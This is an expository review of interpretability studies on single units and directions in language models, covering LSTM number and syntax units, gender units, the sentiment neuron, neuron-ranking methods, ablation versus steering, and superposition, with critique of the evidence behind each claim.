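They trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988, and then applied it at each later token. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number. Their score, the area under the curve, is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0 when the classifier gets every case backwards. It stayed fairly high as far as the second "the", then fell to zero around the second noun, which means that the activity still carried number very clearly, but the number of "cars" instead of "boy". Classifiers that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 stayed accurate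 throughout.

Ten other units in the second layer had output weights that separated singular from plural verb forms. The cell state of each unit indicated the number of the latest noun with a score above 0.9 and switched when a new noun appeared. Lakretz and colleagues call these short-range number units to distinguish them from the two long-range units.

Removing the ten units together lowered accuracy on the easier sentences more than removing random sets of ten did (p < 0.01, based on 1,000 sets). So did removing all twelve number units. Testing one unit at a time would have missed the ten, because other units can compensate when one is removed. The ten were identified from their output weights, and removing them together confirmed that they matter as a group. This doesn't show that all ten contribute equally, or that each contributes at all.

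The short-range units may also cause agreement errors. Lakretz and colleagues observed that units 776 and 988 nearly always held the correct grammatical number, even in sentences where the model chose the wrong verb. They suspect that short-range units responding to the nearer noun outweighed these two, but did not test this. A simple test would be to remove the ten short-range units and check whether those errors disappear.

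### Syntactic depth and unit 1150

The number units work only if their gates open at the subject, stay shut through a second noun and open again after the verb. This timing requires information about the sentence's structure, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track syntactic depth, measured as the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count runs 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4.

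Depth tends to grow with position in the sentence, so a unit that only counted words could seem to track depth. To prevent this, Lakretz and colleagues chose 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences so that the words evenly covered every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8. A linear model that used the hidden activations of all the units explained 85% of the variation in depth in sentences it had not seen (R² = 0.85). Word frequency made almost no difference.

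This result shows only that depth can be decoded from the units together. Lakretz and colleagues gave the name "syntax units" to the few units whose weights in the linear model were more than three standard deviations from the mean. Large weights can be misleading when units are correlated, so the researchers also removed these units as a group. This lowered accuracy significantly more than removing random sets of the same size, both on the natural test set and in three of the four template conditions where the nouns differed in number. In the fourth condition ("The boys near the car"), the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052).

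The cell state of one syntax unit, 1150, rises from the subject to its verb and drops sharply right after it. It does this even when adverbs, a phrase with a second noun, or relative clauses with their own verbs come between the subject and the verb, so the unit cannot simply be reacting to the next verb. The other syntax units had no easily readable pattern and no clear connections to the number units.

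Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the number units. Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each incoming weight by the sending unit's largest hidden activation and expressed the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean.

| Connection from unit 1150 | To 776 | To 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While 1150 is positive, these weights push the forget gates open and the input gates shut, so the number units, 776 and 988, keep their stored values. When 1150 turns negative after the verb, the same weights have the opposite effect, so the number units can replace the old value with a new one. The timing is also consistent with this, because the gates at each token depend on the hidden activations from the previous token. If 1150 first turns positive at the subject, it can't affect the number units until the next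 word, which leaves the input gate free to open at the subject. If 1150 is still low at the subject, that could be why the input gate closes only partly at the next word.

The number units are also connected to each other. Each has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates, but both units hold negative values, so an active unit pushes the other's gates shut. This should make it harder for both to signal a number at once.

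### What ablation showed and what weights and traces suggest

The account of a singular unit, a plural unit and a syntax unit that controls them is based on several kinds of evidence, though it is often presented as a single finding.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model needs 776 for plural subjects and 988 for singular ones when another noun intervenes | Removing each unit alone |
| The ten short-range units support agreement in easy sentences | Removing all ten together |
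| The syntax units support agreement across another noun | Removing them together |
| 776 and 988 store number at the subject and keep it until the verb | Gate and cell-state traces |
| 776 and 988 raise the probability of the matching verb forms | Output weights and the signs of their cell states |
| 1150 tracks the span from subject to verb | Cell-state traces |
| 1150 controls the gates of 776 and 988 | Connection weights and traces |
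| 776 and 988 inhibit each other | Connection weights and traces |

The evidence is weakest for the claim that unit 1150 controls the number units' gates. Its weights to those gates are extreme, but each gate adds up 1,300 inputs, and many small ones could together outweigh a large one. Lakretz and colleagues removed every unit individually, and only removing 776 or 988 consistently brought accuracy down to chance. If 1150 alone controlled the gates, removing it should have had a larger effect, so other units probably supply some of the same signal.

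A direct test would be to change unit 1150 and record the gates of units 776 and 988. Making 1150 negative at "near the" in "The boy near the cars" should open their input gates, so that 988 loses "singular" and 776 stores "plural". Another test could run the singular and plural versions of a sentence and swap the cell states of 776 and 988 between the two runs just before the verb. If these units determine the verb form in such sentences, the model's preferred form should switch. That would be stronger evidence than the effect of removing the units, because it would be a specific change in the answer rather than a general decline in performance.

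### Italian models and a prediction about nested sentences

In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether the English result was an accident of one network's training. They analysed the Italian model released with the English one and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights.

They removed units in order of individual effect and measured accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular second noun. On average, removing two of the 1,300 units reduced accuracy to chance, and removing three was enough for every model. Removing more units lowered average accuracy to about 10%, which means the models chose the singular verb about 90% of the time. All 20 models therefore defaulted to the singular and relied on a few units to signal a plural.

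In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English number units, but how it stored number varied. In seven models, including the original, a single unit encoded both numbers with opposite signs. The original model's unit 815, for example, is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Zeroing such a unit removes the evidence for both numbers, unlike zeroing unit 988. The model's default then determines which sentences it handles worse.

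The same method worked for gender in sentences where another noun comes between the subject and the adjective that has to match it. After three removals, accuracy was 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones, with no sign of a default gender.

Lakretz and colleagues then used the mechanism to predict that, if so few units can carry number over a distance, the model should have trouble keeping track of the number of two subjects at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the number units should already be storing the number of "boy" when the model reaches "farmer". The short-range units can't help much, because "fathers" comes between "farmer" and "watches".

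When the two subjects in these sentences differed in number, the original Italian model did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb, even though that verb is further from its subject. When nothing separated the inner subject from its verb, as in "The boy that the farmer watches", the model made many errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance. It made almost no errors when one clause ended before the next began.

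The mechanism correctly predicted which verb would be difficult and what kind of error the model would make, in sentences that weren't used to find the units. This supports it more strongly than another round of ablation would. It isn't proof, because such sentences are rare in the training text and the model may handle them badly for other reasons too. In a matching experiment, 61 Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. But they stayed slightly above chance, and a longer gap between the inner subject and its verb did not significantly increase the effect of mismatched subjects. These results give little reason to think that people depend on a store as small as the model's.

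### Gender agreement in French

French gender is a useful test because most nouns' gender can't be worked out from their meaning. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) showed that an LSTM could track gender over as many as 11 intervening words, and proposed using ablation to look for gender units. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) did this with eight two-layer models trained on French Wikipedia from different random starting weights. Three of the models shared weights between their input and output word vectors.

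Each model had between one and five units whose removal significantly disrupted agreement, by over 40% in some sentences with a second noun of the other gender. In the model Sukumaran and colleagues describe most fully, unit 870 matters for gender with plural nouns, unit 1098 for gender more broadly, and unit 958 mainly for longer gaps and intervening nouns. The gender units' activity changes at the noun, and they keep the gender information until the adjective or participle that has to agree with the noun. Sukumaran and colleagues call 958 a syntax unit, but there is less evidence for this label than for unit 1150's, since they report neither a test of syntactic depth nor 958's connections to the gender units.

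The number of significant units depends on the cutoff. Sukumaran and colleagues marked a drop as significant if it was more than three standard deviations below the average for all units. With 1,300 units and normally distributed effects, about two would pass this test by chance for each sentence type. The main units are clearly not chance results, because their effects are large and the same units recur across many sentence types. A unit that passes only once, by a small margin, could have passed by chance. The paper's summary table lists no more than three units for any model.

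In the French models, removing gender units hurt feminine agreement far more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues interpret this as a masculine default, similar to the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found. The Italian models showed no masculine default. The studies also used different sentences and ways of selecting units, so it isn't clear whether French and Italian models really differ.

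The same units were critical for gender agreement on both adjectives ("la robe est bleue") and past participles ("la robe est tombée"). This is causal evidence that the two kinds of agreement share units, though the constructions are very similar. In both, "est" comes between the noun and the word that agrees with it, and the adjective and participle take the same gender endings.

### Do different kinds of agreement share units in large language models?

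Kryvosheieva and colleagues asked the same question about more types of agreement in their seven transformers. In English, a verb agrees with its subject ("the dogs bark"), a determiner with its noun ("these dogs") and a reflexive pronoun with the noun it refers to ("the girl saw herself"). For each type, they took the 1% of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, then counted how many units each pair of types shared. The overlap expected by chance would be about 1%.

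The selection was consistent. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences for one phenomenon into two halves and selected units using each half separately, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%. Overlap between phenomena was lower and varied by type.

| Type of agreement | Overlap within the type | With other types of agreement | With other grammatical phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
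| Determiner and noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Reflexive pronoun | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Different kinds of agreement share about three times as many units with each other as with other grammatical phenomena. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general-purpose grammar unit. In one of the models, Gemma, languages with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject–verb agreement (a correlation of 0.46 across 57 languages).

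One of the study's controls makes the result less clear. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning but left its grammar intact. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. They note that this is lower than the overlap between types of agreement, but for reflexive pronouns the difference is only two percentage points. The 13.3% overlap is also higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may be responding to an unexpected noun or verb form rather than to agreement.

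The overlap also shows that the shared units activate for different types of agreement, but not that the model uses them for each type. Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the units for each phenomenon and tested the model on that same phenomenon. To find out whether two types of agreement depend on the shared units, one would remove the units selected for subject-verb agreement and test the model on determiner-noun agreement. The average effect of removing units ranged from 20.9% in Gemma to 0.8% in DeepSeek, so high activation was a poor guide to importance in at least one model.

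These results are hard to compare with those for units 776 and 988, because one per cent of the units in these transformers is about 675 to 1,310 units, whereas removing one or two was enough to disrupt agreement in the LSTMs. The experimenters also chose how many units to remove, so that number doesn't show how many the models need. Removing units in ranked order, as in the Italian study, would show whether losing just a few causes most of the disruption.

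## Testing whether a property sits in one unit or is spread over many

Removing one or two units from the Gulordava model disrupted agreement in difficult sentences, even though ten other units also carried grammatical number. A unit can therefore matter a great deal without being the only one that holds the information. An analyst can also read a property very accurately from a unit when the model makes no use of that information. Saying that a property "sits in" a unit may therefore mean that the property can be read from the unit, that the model relies on the unit for it, or that no other unit holds it, and each claim needs its own test.

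| Claim | Test | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The unit carries the property | Fit a classifier to that unit alone | It does little better than guessing on new text |
| No other units carry it | Fit a classifier to all the other units | They do about as well without the unit |
| The model uses the unit for it | Ablate the unit in the running model, or force it to a chosen value | The relevant predictions stay the same |

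A made-up layer shows how the answers can differ. Unit A is at +1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones. A hundred other units average +0.2 in positive reviews and −0.2 in negative ones, with noise of standard deviation 1. A threshold on any one of these hundred classifies 58% of reviews correctly, but if their noise is independent, a threshold on their sum classifies 98% correctly. Sentiment can therefore be read from unit A alone or from the other units together. If the output weights use the sum and ignore unit A, the model doesn't use the clearest sentiment unit in the layer.

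Ablation and forcing can also give different results. Ablation tests whether the unit is necessary for the model's behavior, while forcing tests whether the unit can influence that behavior. If other units carry the same information, the unit may be unnecessary but still have an influence when forced.

### A single unit for sentiment

The best-known claim that a property sits in one unit concerns the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in their model of Amazon reviews. They ran each labelled review through the model, took the tanh of all 4,096 cell states at the end, and trained a linear classifier on these values with an L1 penalty.

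```
minimise:  prediction error + λ (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_4096|)
```

This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. Radford and colleagues chose it because it worked better with few labelled examples. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), an OpenAI blog post on the same work, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, one of which was highly predictive by itself. That unit's final values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier using all the units.

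The small gap shows that the other units add little to the sentiment unit. Radford and colleagues took it to suggest that this unit holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains, but the other units could still carry the same information. An L1 penalty tends to hide such duplicates. Suppose unit 1 equals the sentiment signal and unit 2 equals 0.8 times the signal. Any weights with w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1 give identical predictions. The L1 penalty is smallest when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so unit 2 disappears from the classifier. A penalty on squared weights is smallest at about w₁ = 0.61 and w₂ = 0.49, which keeps both units.

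Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated text. At +1, the model wrote positive reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews also contained praise. The researchers suggest this may be because the training data has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

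This is good evidence that the unit can influence the output, but the paper shows samples without reporting how often their sentiment matched the setting. Blind ratings of a few hundred samples, including some with other units forced, would have measured the effect. The forced values are also extreme, because an unforced h always stays strictly between −1 and 1. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) later used the same override to choose the sentiment of fake reviews.

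### Taking the sentiment unit away from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, ran the missing test on the other units. They trained classifiers on three sets of units from Radford and colleagues' released model: all the units, the sentiment unit alone, and all the others. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on four datasets.

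| Units available | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three datasets. On the Treebank it raised accuracy by 0.11 points, or a couple of test sentences. The other units therefore carry nearly all the sentiment information too. Using the unit alone gave accuracy about 3 points lower than using the full set on the three datasets of short texts, but only 0.8 points lower on IMDB, the dataset behind Radford and colleagues' claim.

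Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each with 100 randomly chosen units. Most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so that unit can't explain why most of the classifiers did better. But each classifier used 100 units rather than one, and many weak signals can add up to a strong one, as in the made-up layer. The result refutes the claim that sentiment is found only in this unit, though the unit may still be unusually informative.

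They also removed each unit in turn and retrained the classifier. The most helpful removal raised accuracy on the Treebank from 91.76% to 92.15%, and they concluded that some units hinder classification. This gain is weak evidence, because the best of 4,096 removals would probably show a small gain by chance.

None of these tests removed the unit from the language model. Donnelly and Roegiest let the model read the review normally, then deleted the unit's value from the classifier's inputs. During reading, the unit's hidden activation had fed into the gates of every other unit at every byte, so some of the sentiment information in the other units may have come from it. Fixing the unit at zero while the model reads, then training a classifier on the other units, would show whether it did. Measuring the model's next-byte prediction error in the same run would show whether its predictions depend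 on the unit. Neither study reports this, so the evidence that the model uses the unit still comes from the generated samples.

The unit itself seems to be a repeatable result. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, they found another strongly predictive unit, with the opposite sign. They note that Nvidia's reproduction also found the opposite sign.

Sentiment can also appear more or less concentrated depending on when the analyst records the units. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit over the whole text instead of taking its final value, the classifier gave large weights to more units. The final values depended heavily on the last few words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier based on final values from 91.76% to 52.17%, while the one based on averages stayed at about 89%. These classifiers used all the units,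 but the result fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

### Ranking units by classifier weight

The same approach can rank units for any property with labelled examples. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained linear classifiers to predict labels such as a word's part of speech from the activations of units in LSTM translation and language models. They combined the L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights so that the classifier could spread weight across groups of correlated units. They then ranked the units by the absolute values of their weights.

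To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10% of units. In one version, they set the other units to zero and left the classifier unchanged. In another, they retrained the classifier on the kept units. The table gives accuracy for the language models and for a baseline that assigns each word its most frequent label without using the model.

| Task | Baseline | All units | Top 10%, unchanged | Bottom 10%, unchanged | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
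|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 92.4 | 41.6 | 23.8 | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| English word meaning | 84.2 | 86.0 | 49.7 | 21.9 | 78.9 | 67.8 |

Testing the unchanged classifier reveals little about where the information is, because it learned its weights with every unit present and depends most on the units with large weights. Retraining the classifier is more informative. When retrained on only the bottom 10% of units, it reaches 62.4% accuracy on English parts of speech, but retraining on the top 10% gives far higher accuracy, so the information is widely but unevenly distributed.

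A classifier that uses all the units beats the baseline by only 1.3 points in English and falls short of it in French. It could do almost as well by identifying each word and assigning its usual label, so the top units may identify words rather than grammatical categories. Testing on words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, would distinguish these two possibilities.

Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many of the highest-weighted units it took to reach a quarter of the total weight for each label in the translation models. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, the end of a sentence fewer than ten, and names of months a couple. It makes sense that a small, closed set of words needs fewer units. The counts also depend on the penalties, since a stronger L1 penalty would make every property look more concentrated. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language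 Models* (2020) applies the same ranking to later models.

### Finding units that recur across models

A search that uses labels can find only properties that somebody thought to label. In their other method, Dalvi and colleagues avoid this limit by training three models on different parts of the data and looking for units that behave alike in more than one of them.

```
score of unit j in model i = the highest correlation between its activations
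                             and those of any unit in another model
```

They then zeroed units, starting from the top or the bottom of this ranking. In the LSTM language models, zeroing the top units increased prediction error much more than zeroing the bottom ones. The translation models showed the same pattern. Removing the top 50 units (2.5%) lowered BLEU, the standard translation score, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Removing units in order of their classifier weights hurt translation less than removing them by the cross-model ranking, so a unit's importance for predicting parts of speech was an imperfect guide to its importance for translation.

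Several of the top units tracked a word's position in the sentence. Both of Dalvi and colleagues' methods found the same position units, which is reassuring, but ranking units by their correlation between models may mostly pick out simple signals that every model learns. If only one model uses a single unit for some function, that unit would rank low even if the model depended on it.

The formula also uses the signed correlation rather than its absolute value. The sign of an LSTM unit is set arbitrarily during training, so two units with the same function can have a correlation of −1, and the formula would treat them as a poor match. The original and retrained sentiment units are such a pair. Taking the absolute value would fix this.

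### Information the model encodes and information it uses

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticise neuron rankings based on classifiers. They studied two transformers, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, and separated the quality of a ranking from the quality of the classifier that evaluates it. In some cases, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking. The better scores came partly from memorising words, which they measured by giving each word a random label and testing how well the classifier could learn those labels. The same control would have helped interpret Dalvi and colleagues' small margins over the baseline.

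Their other objection is that a classifier shows what the activations encode, which may not be what the model uses. They compared rankings from two classifiers with a simple ranking that needs no classifier and orders neurons by how much their average activation differs between labels, such as masculine and feminine. The simple ranking was usually the worst for classification. But when they changed each ranking's top neurons and let the model continue, the simple ranking usually had the largest effect on the intended property, with the fewest neurons changed.

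How they changed the neurons mattered even more. Shifting each neuron towards its average for the other label worked much better than zeroing it. In most cases, they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons in a layer without affecting the output.

```
new value = old value + α × (average for the other label − average for this label)
```

In one layer of BERT, shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender caused errors in 49% of predictions. The intended error, the right word in the wrong gender, occurred in 37% of predictions. Zeroing the same neurons caused errors in 1% of predictions and never produced the intended error.

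There is still a case for unit analysis, because shifting 50 well-chosen neurons out of 768 was enough to change the gender of many words, while shifting the lowest-ranked neurons had no effect. Antverg and Belinkov see the damage from changing too many neurons as a reason to study individual ones. They object to choosing units by classifier weight without testing them further.

The shifting method would be easy to apply to an LSTM with two changes. The first is to start with a multiplier α of 1, which would move a typical singular value only as far as a typical plural one. Antverg and Belinkov used an α of up to 8, which can push a neuron far beyond its normal range. The second is to divide the difference between averages by each unit's standard deviation before ranking cell states. Cell states have no fixed limit, and the undivided difference tends to rank units with large values higher.

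### Selective units and important units

Clear responses attract analysts to a unit, so it matters whether they predict the unit's importance to the network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested this in image classifiers by measuring how strongly each unit preferred one class of image, then removing the unit and measuring how much performance dropped.

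```
selectivity = (m_top − m_rest) / (m_top + m_rest)
```

Here m_top is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and m_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. Networks that had memorised random labels also depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real patterns. The researchers warn that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and list the sentiment unit among earlier examples of such work.

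*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replies that the overall score hides damage to specific classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds barely changed average accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy on bed-related classes. With 1,000 classes, a unit whose removal cuts accuracy on one class from 80% to 30% lowers the average by only 0.05 points. The LSTM results on agreement support this view, since removing unit 988 had little effect on a mixed set of natural sentences but a large effect on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. Morcos and colleagues also note that they measured selectivity for classes, not features in general, so their result may not extend to a unit that tracks quotations.

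*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalising class selectivity during training, and found that the networks did not need it and sometimes performed better without it. This is good evidence that selective units aren't essential to neural networks in general. But a particular trained LSTM can still rely on a quotation unit, even if another model could do the same job with a distributed code.

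### A direction for case in a Hindi-Urdu LSTM

If a property is spread over many units, the analyst can look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of units treated as one variable. In *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon (2025) looked for directions that encode grammatical case. They used the same model design as Gulordava and colleagues and trained the model on about 250 million morphemes (meaningful parts of words).

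In Hindi-Urdu, the verb agrees with the subject unless the subject has the ergative marker *-ne*. In that case, the verb agrees with the object, unless the object has the accusative marker *-ko*. If both have markers, the verb takes a default masculine form. The model chose the right gender in 81% of test sentences, so it had learned much of this rule. Ozaki and colleagues then searched for directions that indicated whether each marker was present.

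1. Train a linear classifier to detect the marker from the hidden activations at a chosen position.
2. Scale its weights to length 1 and save them as the direction b₁.
3. Remove the part of every activation vector that lies along b₁.
4. Train another classifier on what remains to get b₂, and repeat as needed.
5. Change the activations along these directions while the model reads a sentence, and see whether its choice of gender changes.

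```
new h = h − α × (sum over j of (h · b_j) b_j)
```

Setting α = 1 in the formula removes the information along these directions, and setting α = 2 reverses it. For example, two units might have activations of 0.50 and 0.25, with a single direction whose weights are 0.6 and 0.8.

| α | New activations | Value along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.20, −0.15 | 0.0 |
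| 2 | −0.10, −0.55 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −1.00, −1.75 | −2.0 |

Ozaki and colleagues report results for α = 5 and say that smaller values gave qualitatively similar results. In this example, α = 5 gives one unit an activation of −1.75, which no LSTM unit can reach without an edit. The table below compares the predicted and observed effects of the edits they made right after the subject for ergative case and right after the object for accusative case.

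| Markers in the sentence | Edit | Predicted agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Add ergative | Object | As predicted |
| Accusative only | Add ergative | Default masculine | As predicted |
| Ergative only | Remove ergative | Subject | No clear agreement with either |
| None, or accusative only | Reverse accusative | Subject, as before | As predicted |
| Ergative only | Add accusative | Default masculine | Still the object |

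Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the model encodes both cases linearly and uses them to compute agreement. The evidence is reasonably good for ergative case, where one edit reversed the model's preference. It is much weaker for accusative case, because the only edit that should have changed the agreement did not. The fourth row correctly predicted no change, but there would also be no change if the direction were irrelevant. They acknowledge that they did not test random directions, so some of the ergative effect could be general disruption. However, disruption would more naturally reduce performance to chance than reverse the preference.

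Editing ergative case after the object also worked, but less well, so the model still carries information about the subject's marker at that point. However, Ozaki and colleagues trained separate classifiers at the two positions, so the information may lie in a different direction at each. The forget gates could cause such a change because they act on each unit separately. Using the directions from the subject to edit the activations after the object would test this.

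The study also leaves open how many units each direction involves. For a direction of length 1, a simple estimate is

```
effective number of units = 1 / (b_1⁴ + b_2⁴ + … + b_n⁴)
```

where b₁ to b_n are now the weights of a single direction on each unit. It equals 1 if one unit has all the weight and 650 if 650 units share it equally. An estimate near 1 would mean that the search had found a single case unit. A large estimate is harder to interpret, since a classifier without an L1 penalty may spread its weight over many units that carry the same information.

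### More features than units

A layer of 650 units has at most 650 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent more than 650 features if their directions overlap slightly and few are active at once. This is called superposition. For example, two units can represent three features using directions 120 degrees apart.

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
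| B | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features. Its highest values all come from A, but its lowest values come from both B and C, so a list of the contexts with the lowest values would look like a mixture. When only one feature is active, the two units' values together identify it exactly. If A and B are both active at full strength, the units' values are 0.50 and 0.87, the same as for C at full strength with its sign reversed. The code therefore depends on such combinations being rare, or on features never being negative.

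Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover features of this kind. A sparse autoencoder encodes each activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list.

```
z = max(0, W_e h + b_e)          feature values
h′ = W_d z + b_d                 rebuilt activations
minimise:  |h − h′|² + λ × (sum of z)
```

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Matrix factorisation can also find such directions, but it needs no encoder network. The analyst stacks the activations for all tokens into a matrix H and looks for two matrices, Z and D, whose product ZD approximates H. Each row of D is a direction, and Z contains the strength of each direction at each token. The common version requires every entry to be non-negative, which doesn't suit LSTMs because h can be negative. Applying that constraint only to Z avoids the problem.

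These methods find directions without labels, but what they find depends on the number of features and the strength of the penalty. The analyst still has to test whether the model uses each feature, as with a unit. Evidence from transformers gives little reason to assume that features will be better than units. Arora and colleagues got equally sparse descriptions from ordinary neurons, and van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for the descriptions of individual features were barely repeatable.

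Adding up directions also can't represent order unless the directions include it. If an activation vector were just the sum of directions for the numbers in a sequence, it would be the same for 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks instead combine each item with its position.

```
h = W × (sum over positions of  item vector ⊗ position vector) + b
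```

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. They tested the formula on simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 units, trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They fitted it to the activations each network had after reading the sequence, then replaced those activations with the formula's output. On average across the three designs and two tasks, the networks still produced the right answer 99.97% of the time, and the formula explained about 94% of the variation in the activations.

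This account allows for interpretable units but doesn't predict them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* illustrates why with pairs of letters, where A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3. If each unit stores one letter, CA is (3, 1) and AC is (1, 3), so each letter can be read from a single unit. If the matrix W instead makes one unit store the sum and the other the difference, CA becomes (4, 2) and AC becomes (4, −2). The two units together hold the same information as before, but the first has the same value for CA and AC, and neither identifies a letter by itself.

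Copying six numbers is much simpler than modelling language, and Zhang and McCoy's tests on English sentences used only transformers. For the large language models among them, the formula explained at least 60% of the variation on sentences with one fixed structure. One could extend the test to an LSTM language model by fitting the formula to sentences such as "The boy near the cars", with whether each noun is singular or plural as the item and its grammatical role as the position. If the fitted directions for the subject's number had most of their weight on units 776 and 988, the result would be consistent with the single-unit account.

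## Grouping units by the inputs that trigger them

Lakretz and colleagues found their ten short-range number units by searching for output weights that separate singular from plural verbs, so they had chosen the property in advance. An analyst can also search for groups without choosing a property, by running text through the model and finding units whose activations rise and fall together. This may reveal groups that nobody expected, but it will also produce meaningless ones, because a layer of 650 units has 210,925 pairs and some will match by chance.

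### Clustering moments and clustering units

The recorded values form a table with one row per unit and one column per token. Clustering the rows groups units that behave alike across the text. Clustering the columns instead groups tokens at which the whole layer is in a similar state, so it doesn't show which units belong together.

Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, clustered moments in the model's processing of text. They trained a character-level LSTM with three layers of 512 units on *War and Peace* and recorded the third layer's hidden activations and output gates. Their clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions of points without needing the number of clusters in advance, and it leaves out points that don't fit any cluster.

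The hidden activations on the first 50,000 characters formed 67 clusters. Many reflected spelling. For example, one contained letters that often come before an "h", as in "with" and "which". The clusters of spaces tended to reflect the word before the space. One contained spaces after "he", "she" and "who", and another spaces after certain prepositions.

Hiebert and colleagues then clustered only the spaces and line breaks in the first 250,000 characters, and labeled the word before each one with a part-of-speech tagger. The table gives the precision and recall of four clusters when each is used to detect a word class.

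| Words before the space | Recorded value | Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| will, might, could, don't | hidden activation | modal verbs | 59% | 90% |
| asked, replied, cried | hidden activation | past-tense verbs | 100% | 4.5% |
| beautiful, terrified, mournful | hidden activation | adjectives | 84% | 4% |
| nation, conversation, opinion | output gate | singular nouns | 96% | 4% |

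The tagger mislabeled words like "don't" as nouns, and correcting this raises the precision for modal verbs to about 80%. That cluster comes close to being a whole grammatical class, while each of the others is only a narrow part of one, such as verbs of speech that always follow the end of a quotation. Hiebert and colleagues chose these clusters because they were interesting, and report that 71% of all clusters either contained only one or two words or depended on the preceding punctuation.

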